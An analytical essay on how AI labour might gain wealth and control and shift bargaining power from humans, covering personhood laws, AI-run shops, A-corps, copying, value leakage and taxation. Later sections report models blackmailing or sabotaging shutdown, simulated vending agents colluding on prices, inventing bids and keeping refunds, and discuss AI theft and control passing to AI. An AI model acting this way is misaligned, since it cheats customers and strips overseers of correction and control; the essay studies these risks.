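# Economic and military power accumulated by AI labour, and what it would do to bargaining between humans and AI

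## What would it mean for AI workers to have bargaining power?

AI labour is work that AI systems do in place of human workers, such as writing software, answering customers or trading stocks. The term applies whether or not the systems have goals of their own. Economists, philosophers and legal scholars have begun to ask what would happen to the balance of power between humans and AI if AI labour became a large part of the economy. They take seriously the possibility that AI systems could come to hold wealth, and perhaps military power, and that humans would then have to accept worse terms when dealing with them.

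On its face, AI workers seem unable to have bargaining power, because the law treats an AI system as property and its owner keeps whatever it earns. According to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), the vast majority of legal systems recognise only two kinds of person: human beings, and "juridical" persons such as companies. A legislature could add AI to the list, but several American states have passed laws to rule that out. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to AI. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 849*. By June 2026, at least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

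The most explicit text is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill still pending that June. It would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to property, and from serving as a company's director or manager. Any assets an AI generated or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

AI workers can't legally own a bank account. How they could still have power over people depends on which of three quite different situations one has in mind.

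### Tools, delegated control, and AI with assets of its own

Picture a freight company that hands its buying, routing and pricing to AI agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Suppose first that the agents are a tool. The managers set the policy and the agents carry it out, and if the managers change their minds, the agents change what they do. The company might still crush its competitors and lay off half its staff, but that would shift power from some humans to other humans. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, concludes that if AI stays a tool, everyone else has to bargain with the people who control it. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, similarly separates the danger of a group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves from the danger of AI systems seizing power.

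Now suppose the agents control trucks and money that the company still legally owns. They have negotiated ten thousand contracts that nobody at the company has read, and the people who used to do the job left three years ago. The managers have the formal authority to overrule the agents, but they mostly don't because doing so would stop deliveries.

An AI might instead hold assets for its own goals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical system whose designers built it to seek funding and pay its own server costs so that it could run indefinitely, perhaps with no identifiable owner. Such a system would control its earnings even if no court recognised it as their legal owner.

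AI used as a tool shifts power among humans, while delegated control and AI that owns assets shift power from humans to AI. This distinction does little for workers who lose their jobs, but the two kinds of shift need different remedies. Taxes, competition law and elections can restrain an owner who has grown too powerful. They are much less effective against an AI system whose decisions nobody can check, or reverse without unacceptable harm.

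The boundary between a tool and delegated control is blurry. It seems to depend on whether the owner could take the assets back without unbearable losses, and whether the system would ever use them differently from how the owner wants. If the agents always did exactly what the managers would have chosen, the managers' loss of practical control would not have harmed them so far. Mohseni points out that this is a demanding condition, because an AI with no goals of its own has to be perfectly aligned with at least some group of humans, meaning that it acts on what those humans care about. Real systems will probably fall somewhat short, and then it matters a lot how much the owner would lose by taking the assets back.

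### Ownership, control and the kinds of power

The freight example depends on the difference between ownership, which is legal title to an asset, and control, which is the practical ability to decide how it is used. Humans often have one without the other. For example, a saver may own shares through a pension fund without knowing how the fund's managers vote them.

Laws against AI personhood act mainly on ownership. Ohio's bill would deny AI systems any recognised capacity to control property, but the same section assigns to humans the assets that an AI has "managed", which presupposes that AI systems will manage assets. Settling who holds title to those assets doesn't enable a human manager to understand ten thousand contracts. The gap between ownership and control is even wider for weapons. A state owns its tanks, but control of them in a coup depends on whose orders the crews follow, or,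 if software drives the tanks, on who or what directs the software.

"Power" also needs some unpacking. Bales borrows a broad definition from Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk: roughly, power is whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Money is the obvious example. For the purposes of bargaining it helps to be more specific:

- Economic power is the ability to direct resources such as money, land, factories and computing, and so to decide what gets made and who gets paid.
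- Political power is the ability to shape decisions that bind everybody. It is *de jure* when law or an institution grants it, as with a vote or a seat in parliament, and *de facto* when it comes from wealth, organisation or force.
- Military power is the ability to use organised force, or to threaten it credibly.

AI systems have no *de jure* political power today, and statutes like Utah's aim to keep it that way. But they could still hold *de facto* power without any law granting it.

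Bales shows that the argument that any power AI gains is power humans lose conflates two meanings of the word. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when it is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and it can grow on all sides at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and the patients gain years to do what they like. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, is about power-to, so it doesn't imply that humans will end up with less.

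Bales gives two reasons why they still could. Some resources are scarce, so an AI that acquires land or easily mined ore may leave less for others. Power-to can also be a means of getting power-over, for example when a wealthy AI hires people. Bales thinks such employment needn't ruin anyone's life and might even improve it. The effect on the people hired then depends greatly on the terms of their employment.

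### Dividing 100

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics that studies how parties arrive at terms. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) defines a bargaining situation as one in which the players have a common interest in cooperating but conflicting interests over exactly how.

Suppose humans and AI can produce 100 units of value together. If they fail to agree, each side ends up with 20, perhaps because the humans go back to running things by hand and the AI systems have only the electricity and hardware they can secure alone. These fallback amounts are the two sides' disagreement points. Agreement adds 60 to the 40 they would have in total without it. With equal bargaining power, they split the 60 evenly, and each side gets 20 + 30 = 50.

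The even split comes from a solution published by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If humans get x, they gain x − 20 and the AI gains (100 − x) − 20, or 80 − x. The product (x − 20)(80 − x) is largest at x = 50. This assumes that each side values every unit equally. A side that cared much more about its first few units than its last would get a different share.

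The table shows what happens when the disagreement points move.

| Humans' disagreement point | AI's disagreement point | Gain from agreeing | Humans get | AI gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |

In the middle row the AI has become better at managing alone, say because robots now maintain its data centres. The total is still 100 and the humans' disagreement point is still 20, but their share falls by 10. Whenever the AI's disagreement point rises, the humans' share falls by half as much.

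In the bottom row, the humans' fallback has collapsed as well. Maybe nobody remembers how to run the freight network by hand, or AI-run businesses have outbid people for land and energy. The gain from agreeing is larger than in the middle row, 60 rather than 40, so the two sides together have more reason to reach a deal, but the humans still come out worse.

Suppose also that humans had 35 before there was any AI. This pre-AI baseline plays no part in the calculation. In the bottom row, humans accept 30 because the alternative is 0, and they end up poorer than they started. Mohseni emphasizes that bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, so a peaceful agreement that both sides accept can leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met.

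Bargaining power is a party's ability to win a larger share of the gain from agreeing, with the disagreement points held fixed. Muthoo's main example is patience. A union with a large strike fund can wait out a dispute more easily, as can a firm with a full warehouse, and the side that can wait more easily tends to get the better deal. Mohseni adds speed of action and the ability to commit. If the AI in the top row takes two thirds of the 60 instead of half, it gets 20 + 40 = 60 and the humans get 40, the same division as in the middle row. Someone who saw only the final shares couldn't tell whether the AI had become more independent or had gained bargaining power. It also isn't obvious that AI would be the more patient side, since an AI might have to keep paying for servers while it waits.

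Leverage is what one party can withhold from the other, or the losses it can impose on it. It affects bargaining through the disagreement points. As long as humans run the power stations, they can cut the electricity, which helps keep the AI's fallback at 20. Legal, political and military power also matter, because a party may be able to use them to impose a settlement. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (Powell, 1996) adds this option, at some loss, to a standard model in which two players trade offers over a pie, so that neither has to rely on what it can withhold.

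### What the theory assumes about AI

Muthoo describes bargaining as a process of offers and counter-offers. Mohseni uses the theory more loosely. This looser version requires two parties that can have different preferences, even if they turn out to agree. Each must be able to affect how well the other does, and the division of resources must depend on what would happen if they stopped cooperating. The parties don't have to talk, so when the freight company raises its agents' spending limit because refusing would halt deliveries, it has made a concession even if no one asked for it.

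The drawback of this looseness is that, without offers, there is no moment of agreement to observe, and a determined theorist could redescribe almost any dependence as a bargain. The numbers in the table help to work out which way a change pushes the terms, but they don't measure anything in the actual economy.

The theory also does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious, which is an open question. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Mohseni instead infers preferences from behaviour, the way one might say that a chess program wants to protect its queen because this predicts its moves. A law declaring AI non-sentient would therefore not change the analysis.

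To count as a party separate from its owners, AI must act as if it pursues goals, and those goals must be able to differ from the ones its developers intended. Mohseni cites several experiments to argue that researchers have already observed both. Some philosophers would object that nothing can have goals unless it "gives a damn", in John Haugeland's phrase, and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales gives the objection some weight but doubts that it is decisive, since future systems might meet the condition, and goal-seeking in a weaker sense may be enough to cause trouble.

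The scope of an AI system's goals matters at least as much. Bales contrasts a system that has to advise on one stock trade within the next minute with a system that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Only the second system has a use for a bigger share of the 100, however much it already has. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether AI systems will develop such open-ended goals, and he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. If he is right, the table overstates how hard AI would push for a larger share.

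### When "humans" and "AI" are the wrong parties

The example had two players. Muthoo allows a player to be an organisation such as a firm or a country, but a firm has a board that can accept an offer and bind the firm to it. Neither humanity nor the world's AI systems have such a body. Treating each as one party is reasonable when its members want the same thing on the point at issue and none of them can gain by acting against the group, but often neither condition holds.

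If AI is a tool, owners and their AI systems are on one side of the bargaining, and the people who compete with those owners or used to work for them are on the other, so it is wrong to divide the sides into humans and AI.

Humans also undercut each other. Mohseni shows that if AI can get what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input, because rivals bid the price down to that level. Leverage belongs to whoever controls a chokepoint, an input that the other party needs and can get from only one supplier or one united group. So a human share of 50 could mean that the owners of a chip company do very well while most people get only their disagreement payoff, a difference that an average for "humans" would hide.

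The AI side includes rival developers, different models, and many copies and variants of each model. Competition among AI systems to work with humans raises the human share, as long as the systems still need something from humans. Bales adds that if no single system has a decisive advantage, people might ally with some AI systems against others. But AI systems could also ally with one another against humans, and he notes that this depends in part on whether they have better ways of cooperating with one another than with us.

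## How could AI workers come to own or control wealth?

The law leaves an AI system's earnings with the system's owner, but AI systems could still gain ownership or control of wealth in five ways: by managing assets that humans own, running a company or trust, earning wages under rights granted by a legislature, receiving gifts, or taking assets unlawfully. Only earning wages would clearly make an AI a legal owner. The other routes would give it control, which may be enough to change the disagreement points.

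### Managing assets that humans own

This route is already in use, and it could go further without any change in the law. An owner gives an agent a budget and permission to spend it. If the results are good, the owner leaves the profits in the business and widens the permission. After enough rounds, the owner is in the same position as the freight company's managers. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) calls such agents delegates rather than tools, and compares using many of them to directing a distributed workforce.

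The owner can cancel the agent's card. Sharp and colleagues add that cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions act as gatekeepers, since an agent can't do much without access to their systems. But the main obstacle to this route today is that agents are bad at running businesses.

Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by having them run real and simulated businesses. In the first phase of Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

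The second phase went better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The agent ran on newer models, had a web browser and customer-tracking software, and could always see what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

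Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the number of refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it calculated the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and a $15,000 target as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The two agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

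People were there to catch these mistakes, and the shopkeeper couldn't make payments itself, so a human had to handle every purchase. It did much worse with less friendly customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when Wall Street Journal reporters got access to one of the machines, they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses with premises and staff. A lead agent acts as chief executive and sub-agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers, according to Fortune (2026). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that for a San Francisco boutique called Andon Market, the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna picked the stock, designed the logo and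 hired the employees, but Andon Labs helped with permits and is the staff's formal employer, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

The store is losing money, though reports differ on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, puts the loss at $62,000 after four months. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found in September that $60,000 of the $100,000 was left, which would be a loss of $40,000. The two reports may count different costs. Rent alone is about $250 a day. SFGate also found that revenue was far below the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for using a model.

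Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the shop. One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist.

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has done no better. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started in mid-April 2026 with $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that within a month Mona had spent over $16,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink. Mona had arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor seating. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona had lost track of earlier orders because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports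 that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days Mona's token costs matched or exceeded the takings.

An agent that can't cover its own running costs won't accumulate anything. Still, these are only two shops, and plenty of humans lose money on boutiques and cafés. The founders told reporters from the start that they didn't expect the San Francisco store to make much money.

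AI agents have improved much faster in simulations. The research institute Epoch AI describes Vending-Bench 2 as a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund demands. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 then reached a record average of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It was competing against machines run by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

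Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competing models, which could email each other under pseudonyms, began coordinating prices once they learned they would share a street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with its rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

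Agents have been ruthless in a simulation but easy to take advantage of in real shops. Anthropic suspects that its shopkeepers were generous because they were trained to be helpful. The agents in the simulation were told to make more money than the other models, and no human employees were asking them for time off. It would be a mistake to infer from the simulated scores that Opus 5 could run the Stockholm café at a profit, or from the café that agents will stay this bad at business.

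It is becoming easier for AI agents to get access to money. In Project Deal, Anthropic let Claude agents trade its employees' belongings over Slack without needing the employees to approve the deals. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and goods actually changed hands in one of them. In September 2026, Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform where people can hand a business to agents with email, phone and banking access. It is still a research preview with a waiting list.

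### Running a company or trust

An AI could control wealth without being a legal person if it ran a company, because companies are legal persons. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has described how this might work with a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. A human sets up the LLC and adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain piece of software decides. The human then withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

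It is uncertain whether a court would let an AI control an LLC that has no members. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period, though Bayern suggested that two such companies could own each other. A trust could also give an AI control of wealth if its terms told a human trustee to follow the AI's instructions, but the trustee would still owe duties to the trust's beneficiaries, who could go to court.

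Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and later Utah and Tennessee enacted laws against AI personhood, but these laws don't obviously stop a company from taking an AI's orders. Corporate law is stricter in some places, such as Delaware, which requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026). But forming an LLC there requires little more than the details of a registered agent, so the public record may not show who is behind it.

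Tennessee's position is especially strange because it refuses to treat an AI as a person but allows an algorithm to govern a legal person. Like Wyoming, it has a statute that recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, which govern themselves through software, often on a blockchain. Ohio's proposed ban on AI directors and managers would go further than any of these four laws.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AIs would run and humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and any change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. By default the owners would have limited liability, so they would usually risk only what they had invested.

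Arbel and colleagues mainly want to make it possible to tell which AI did what. A single task may involve dozens of copies of several different models, and most of the copies vanish when it is done. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and an act would count as the A-corp's only if it was signed with that key or with a pass derived from it. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could issue narrower passes to other agents. One agent might be allowed only to read network settings, while another could approve purchases of up to $100. Investigators could trace any purchase back through the passes to the A-corp and its owner. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to use A-corps for significant dealings with the public.

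An AI manager with the full key could spend the A-corp's money as it liked, so it would control the money while the human kept legal title to the company. If the manager's goals differed from the owner's, the owner could take all the assets as dividends and wind up the company. Arbel and colleagues point out in a footnote that an owner might instead pay a successful manager a salary by letting it use some of the assets for its own goals. The owner would then be consenting to value leakage, giving part of the new wealth to an AI because the owner earned more that way.

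A-corps could accumulate resources until AIs controlled much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automating human labour will go to someone, and without A-corps they may well go to the few companies that develop the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. They think such a tax may do less damage than a tax on humans, because AIs may not work less to enjoy more leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only as fast as its record of trustworthiness justified.

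The point about tax seems right, and a public register would make the tax easier to collect. The political remedies are less convincing, because they assume that voters will still be able to impose them after A-corps have become rich. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to squander their resources and die out, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and so respond sensibly to fines. But the same process would also favour A-corps that are good at keeping and increasing their wealth.

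### Earning wages

An AI could own its pay only if a legislature gave it private law rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, mainly because they expect trade to make conflict between humans and AI less likely. They note that corporations already have these rights. An AI with such rights would sell its work, pay for its computing, pay its developer what it owed and keep the rest. The pay needn't be in dollars. In one of their examples, humans promise an AI computing power for its own projects in return for a cure for a deadly cancer.

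No AI has these rights, so there is no direct evidence of how granting them would go. Salib and Goldstein describe contracts between humans and AI as unenforceable at best under current law, and American legislatures are moving toward denying AI such rights. AI companies would also have a reason to object, because they would lose their automatic claim on the revenue from their AIs' work.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive argues that this loss would do some good. If AIs could demand wages, a company could recover the cost of training and running them only if they chose to hand over some of the money. Companies would then have a strong commercial reason to build AIs that wanted to share their wages. But the more a company succeeded at this, the less its AIs would keep. Wealth would therefore build up mainly among AIs whose goals differed from their developers', unless developers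 let the AIs that shared their goals save.

### Why copying pushes pay down

Even with full rights, most AI workers might earn very little. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, explained why in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016). He was writing about "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, but the argument applies to any worker that can be copied.

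Suppose an AI accountant costs $1 an hour to run and clients pay $5. Anyone who can start another copy can make $4 an hour from it. Each new copy competes for the same clients, so the price falls until it is close to $1 and copying is no longer profitable. A shortage of human accountants can last for years because it takes decades to raise and train a new one, whereas copying an AI takes minutes. The price would fall even if most copies refused to work for so little, because the owner of one willing copy could duplicate it.

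When chips are scarce, people who want to run AI workers bid up the price of computing, and the running cost rises from $1 towards $5. The owners of chips and data centres then get the money, and the AI worker still earns little more than it costs to run.

An AI worker's pay could stay above its running costs if not everyone can copy it. A developer that keeps its best model to itself can limit the number of copies and charge more for each. An AI with rights over its own copying could do the same. A copy with a long record of good work for a client may also be worth more to that client than a new one, at least for a while. So competition will probably leave some AI workers with at least a thin margin.

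Small savings by each AI worker can add up to a large sum. If a million copies each saved $0.10 an hour (an invented figure), they would together save $876 million a year, because a copy needs no sleep and can work all 8,760 hours. A million humans who each worked 2,000 hours a year and saved at the same rate would save $200 million.

This calculation is easy to misuse. At a running cost of $1 an hour each, the million copies would already have to be a very large business, bringing in about $9.6 billion a year. A rival that cut its price by ten cents an hour would wipe out the savings. If the agent loses money running a café, a million copies would lose a million times as much.

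It also matters whether the copies count as one saver. If they all want the same outcome and don't care which of them brings it about, $876 million is the relevant figure. But Arbel and colleagues observe that an AI may want to achieve something itself, just as someone who hopes to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. Copies with goals like that wouldn't necessarily pool their money, so they might be a million small savers instead of one rich one.

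### Gifts and speculative tokens

An AI can also receive money without earning it. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, ran a chatbot called Truth Terminal that posted on the social network X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October an anonymous user created a cryptocurrency token, Goatseus Maximus, based on a joke religion that the bot had been posting about. The bot promoted the token, and people sent some to its wallet. In November all the tokens together were worth more than $1 billion on paper, but they lost most of that value over the following year.

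The bot's wallet held only a small fraction of the tokens, and a large sale would have pushed down the price. Ayrey also looked after the wallet, so in practice a human decided what happened to the money. The episode still shows that an AI can attract a fortune by being famous at the right moment, even if it isn't good at any kind of work.

Gifts of this sort tend to involve cryptocurrency because American banks have to identify their customers, whereas anyone with the secret key to a crypto wallet can spend the money in it. An AI that held the key could spend the money even if no court regarded it as the owner. But whoever operated its servers might be able to copy the key. The AI would also sooner or later have to deal with a business that wanted to know who was paying, if it wanted to buy computing or hire people. This route seems likely to produce occasional windfalls for a few well-known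 systems rather than a steady income for AI labour in general.

### Taking assets unlawfully

Finally, an AI could steal money or computing power, by fraud or by misusing access that someone had given it for another purpose. To benefit, it would have to move the assets somewhere neither its owner nor the victim could reach, and then use them without getting caught. It would never become the legal owner, and a court could order the assets' return.

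The usual argument that AI systems will seek power applies to theft too. Arbel and colleagues stress that computing power is an especially important resource because an AI can't run without it. They argue that agents with no lawful way to build up assets will look for less visible ways, and that A-corps would give them less reason to do so. The claim about A-corps seems plausible for an agent that expects to keep what it earns, but less so for one that expects its owner to take the money.

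Experiments have shown some of the necessary behaviour, though not the whole sequence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. They also cite a test by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. o3 resisted less when the researchers told it to let "the machine", rather than itself, be shut down. These results are only weak evidence about theft, because a model can resist shutdown without trying to get rich.

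TechRadar reports that when a customer in a vending simulation asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, the model agreed to pay but then kept the money, reasoning that "every dollar matters". This would be cheating if the customer were real, but the money stayed in the balance of the business the model had been instructed to run. This suggests that an agent that cheats is more likely to enrich its owner than itself.

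## Would human owners keep their share of a growing AI economy?

Humans own nearly all the wealth that AI workers might come to hold, including data centres, chip factories, land and companies. If AI took over most paid work, people could in principle stop working and live on dividends, interest and rent, as many retired people already do.

Human owners could keep a share of the AI economy even if a legislature let AI systems own property. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Assadi says that humans could still own "basically anything except AI", including land, the companies that develop AI, other businesses, and the suppliers of data and computing.

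The harder question is whether humans would still own most of the economy after it had doubled in size ten times.

### Living off capital

About a third of GDP has traditionally gone to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, according to Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain why nearly all of it might go to capital in future. In their model, production needs both machines and instructions for them, and neither is much use without the other. Humans supply most of the instructions today. Once AI can supply all of them, instructions become plentiful and physical equipment, including chips and robots, becomes the scarce input, so the owners of that equipment collect almost all the income.

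AI software's share of income also falls towards zero in this model, because software can spread to every machine that can run it. This fits the argument that copying pushes down the pay of AI workers. An AI that had only its labour to sell would earn a tiny part of total income, so it would have to buy machines to become rich.

The result changes if people remain essential for some tasks. Growiec and colleagues find that labour then keeps a substantial share in the long run, because human work becomes the bottleneck. Salib and Goldstein cited a similar effect, cost disease, when a reader asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything. As factories became more productive, manufactured goods got cheaper and people spent more of their income on services that remained slow to provide. If something similar happened with AI, humans would have wages as well as dividends, and it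 would matter less who owned the machines.

### Why the human share could shrink

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that humans could stay in charge of the economy by owning it. Even if they start with all the capital and nobody seizes any of it by force, he expects their share to fall, much as the landed aristocracy's share fell during the Industrial Revolution. He gives five reasons.

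Human owners may lose some of their share because capital changes form. Before industrialisation it was mostly farmland, and families who owned a lot of farmland didn't automatically own factories. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital with much higher returns than today's. He thinks that holding a lot of the old kind could even get in the way, because switching is costly and the new kind is hard to understand. This seems only partly right for the kinds already visible, since investors can buy shares in chip makers now. But many people's main asset is their house, which is a poor way to hold a stake in an automated economy.

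Millidge's second point is that people can't keep their share by buying a little of everything. An index fund holds large established companies, whereas most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from new ones, and no fund holds every startup. Companies that grow very quickly may also need little outside money, so their founders keep most of the shares. There is some evidence that this problem is getting worse. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the proportion of American corporate capital held by private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But when ordinary savers miss out on a startup today, the gains go to founders and early investors, who are human. Poor access to new companies lowers the share of humans as a group only if AI systems are among the founders or shareholders.

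Value leakage is the argument that most directly concerns AI labour. Say a human lends money to a business run by an independent AI. The loan will bring in $100,000, but the lender doesn't know this and asks for $60,000. The AI keeps $40,000, which it can invest. To prevent this, humans would have to act as a single monopolist, so that the AI couldn't borrow elsewhere, and know exactly how much each borrower could pay. Millidge thinks a rapidly changing economy would be far too hard for them to understand that well.

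The lender's ignorance matters only if the AI keeps the $40,000. If a human owns the business, the money goes to the owner, even if the owner doesn't understand where it came from. Millidge says explicitly that he means independent agents. He also thinks there is little direct commercial reason to build them, although companies might end up with them by gradually giving their systems more autonomy. So his argument shows that humans would find leakage very hard to stop once AI systems held assets of their own, but not that leakage is inevitable.

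Millidge also argues that owners have little power over managers. A shareholder with a small stake in five hundred companies has neither the time nor the knowledge to supervise any of them. AI managers would know more than human ones, work faster and perhaps coordinate better with each other. Humans could still own 100% on paper while control passed to AI, as with the freight company whose managers can't read their own contracts. Millidge suspects that humans would lose control long before they lost ownership.

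### How fast would the share fall?

The remaining argument is about dilution. Millidge claims that unless existing owners capture all new value, their share will shrink with each round of growth, even if only 1% of the new value goes to others.

He is right about the direction, but the speed varies enormously. Here is a simple illustration, not taken from any source discussed here. Suppose humans own everything at the start, and each time total wealth doubles, a fraction L of the new wealth that would have gone to humans goes to AI systems instead. After the first doubling, humans have their original 1 unit plus a gain of 1 − L, so they hold 2 − L of a total of 2, a share of 1 − L/2. Every further doubling multiplies their share by the same factor, provided that AI systems keep all the returns on what they already have.

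| Leak rate L | Human share after ten doublings | Doublings until the share is half | Human wealth after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 138 | 974 times the start |
| 10% | 60% | about 14 | 613 times the start |
| 50% | 6% | between 2 and 3 | 58 times the start |

A 1% leak is close to harmless. An economy that doubled 138 times would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size, and it would surely run into physical limits long before that. But a 50% leak would transfer most of the economy to AI within three doublings, which would take about 70 years at 3% annual growth, or three years if the economy doubled every year.

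Millidge guesses that existing owners today capture less than half of new value, which would put L above 50%. But he gives no data for this, and the value these owners miss goes mainly to other humans, such as founders who had no money at 25. We can therefore infer very little from his guess about how much would go to AI systems. Nobody has measured L, and it is currently about zero.

The human share can also fall without any more wealth leaking to AI systems. Suppose AI systems already hold 1% of all wealth and reinvest everything they earn, while humans spend half of their returns on consumption. By the time AI wealth has doubled 16 times, it equals human wealth. Growiec and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which AI systems use their earnings to buy machines while humans run a separate, much slower economy with their own machines and labour. The human share then tends to zero,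 but only if people keep their capital in the slow economy, and they would have a strong incentive to invest in the fast one if they could.

### What a tax would do

Now add a tax to the same model. AI holders pay humans a fraction T of the new wealth that their existing assets produce. If humans hold a share h, the leak costs them L × h of each round's new wealth and the tax brings in T × (1 − h). These amounts are equal, and the share stops moving, when

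h = T / (L + T).

With a leak of 10% and a tax of 20%, humans eventually hold two thirds of all wealth, whether they begin with everything or nothing. If they begin with everything, they still have about 73% after ten doublings. A leak of 50% with the same tax would leave them with 29%. Without a tax, any leak eventually reduces the human share to zero. The outcome therefore depends on how much leaks and whether humans can tax what has leaked.

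A 20% tax on AI income to support humans isn't outlandish. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel compares it to what Americans pay to support retired people. Someone with a six-figure income pays roughly 20% of it to the old, and few people emigrate or break the law to avoid this. Patel suggests that AI systems might support humans in the same way, but might leave or rebel if the rate were 99%. Retired people can also vote, though, and the comparison doesn't show whether humans would keep the political power to collect such a tax.

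A tax on capital, including chips and robots, would be a more lasting source of revenue than a tax on each token an AI model produces. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality at first, but in their model the income from AI software shrinks relative to the economy, and so does the revenue from taxing it.

Unfortunately, capital can move to avoid taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade or more for the other country to have twice as much capital as the one that raised taxes. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes one year. Robot factories also don't need a skilled local workforce, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. Land can't be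 moved, but natural resources receive only about 5% of global income, which is the most that a tax on them could raise. If 5% were the highest rate that governments could impose on AI holders, and the leak were 10%, humans would end up with a third.

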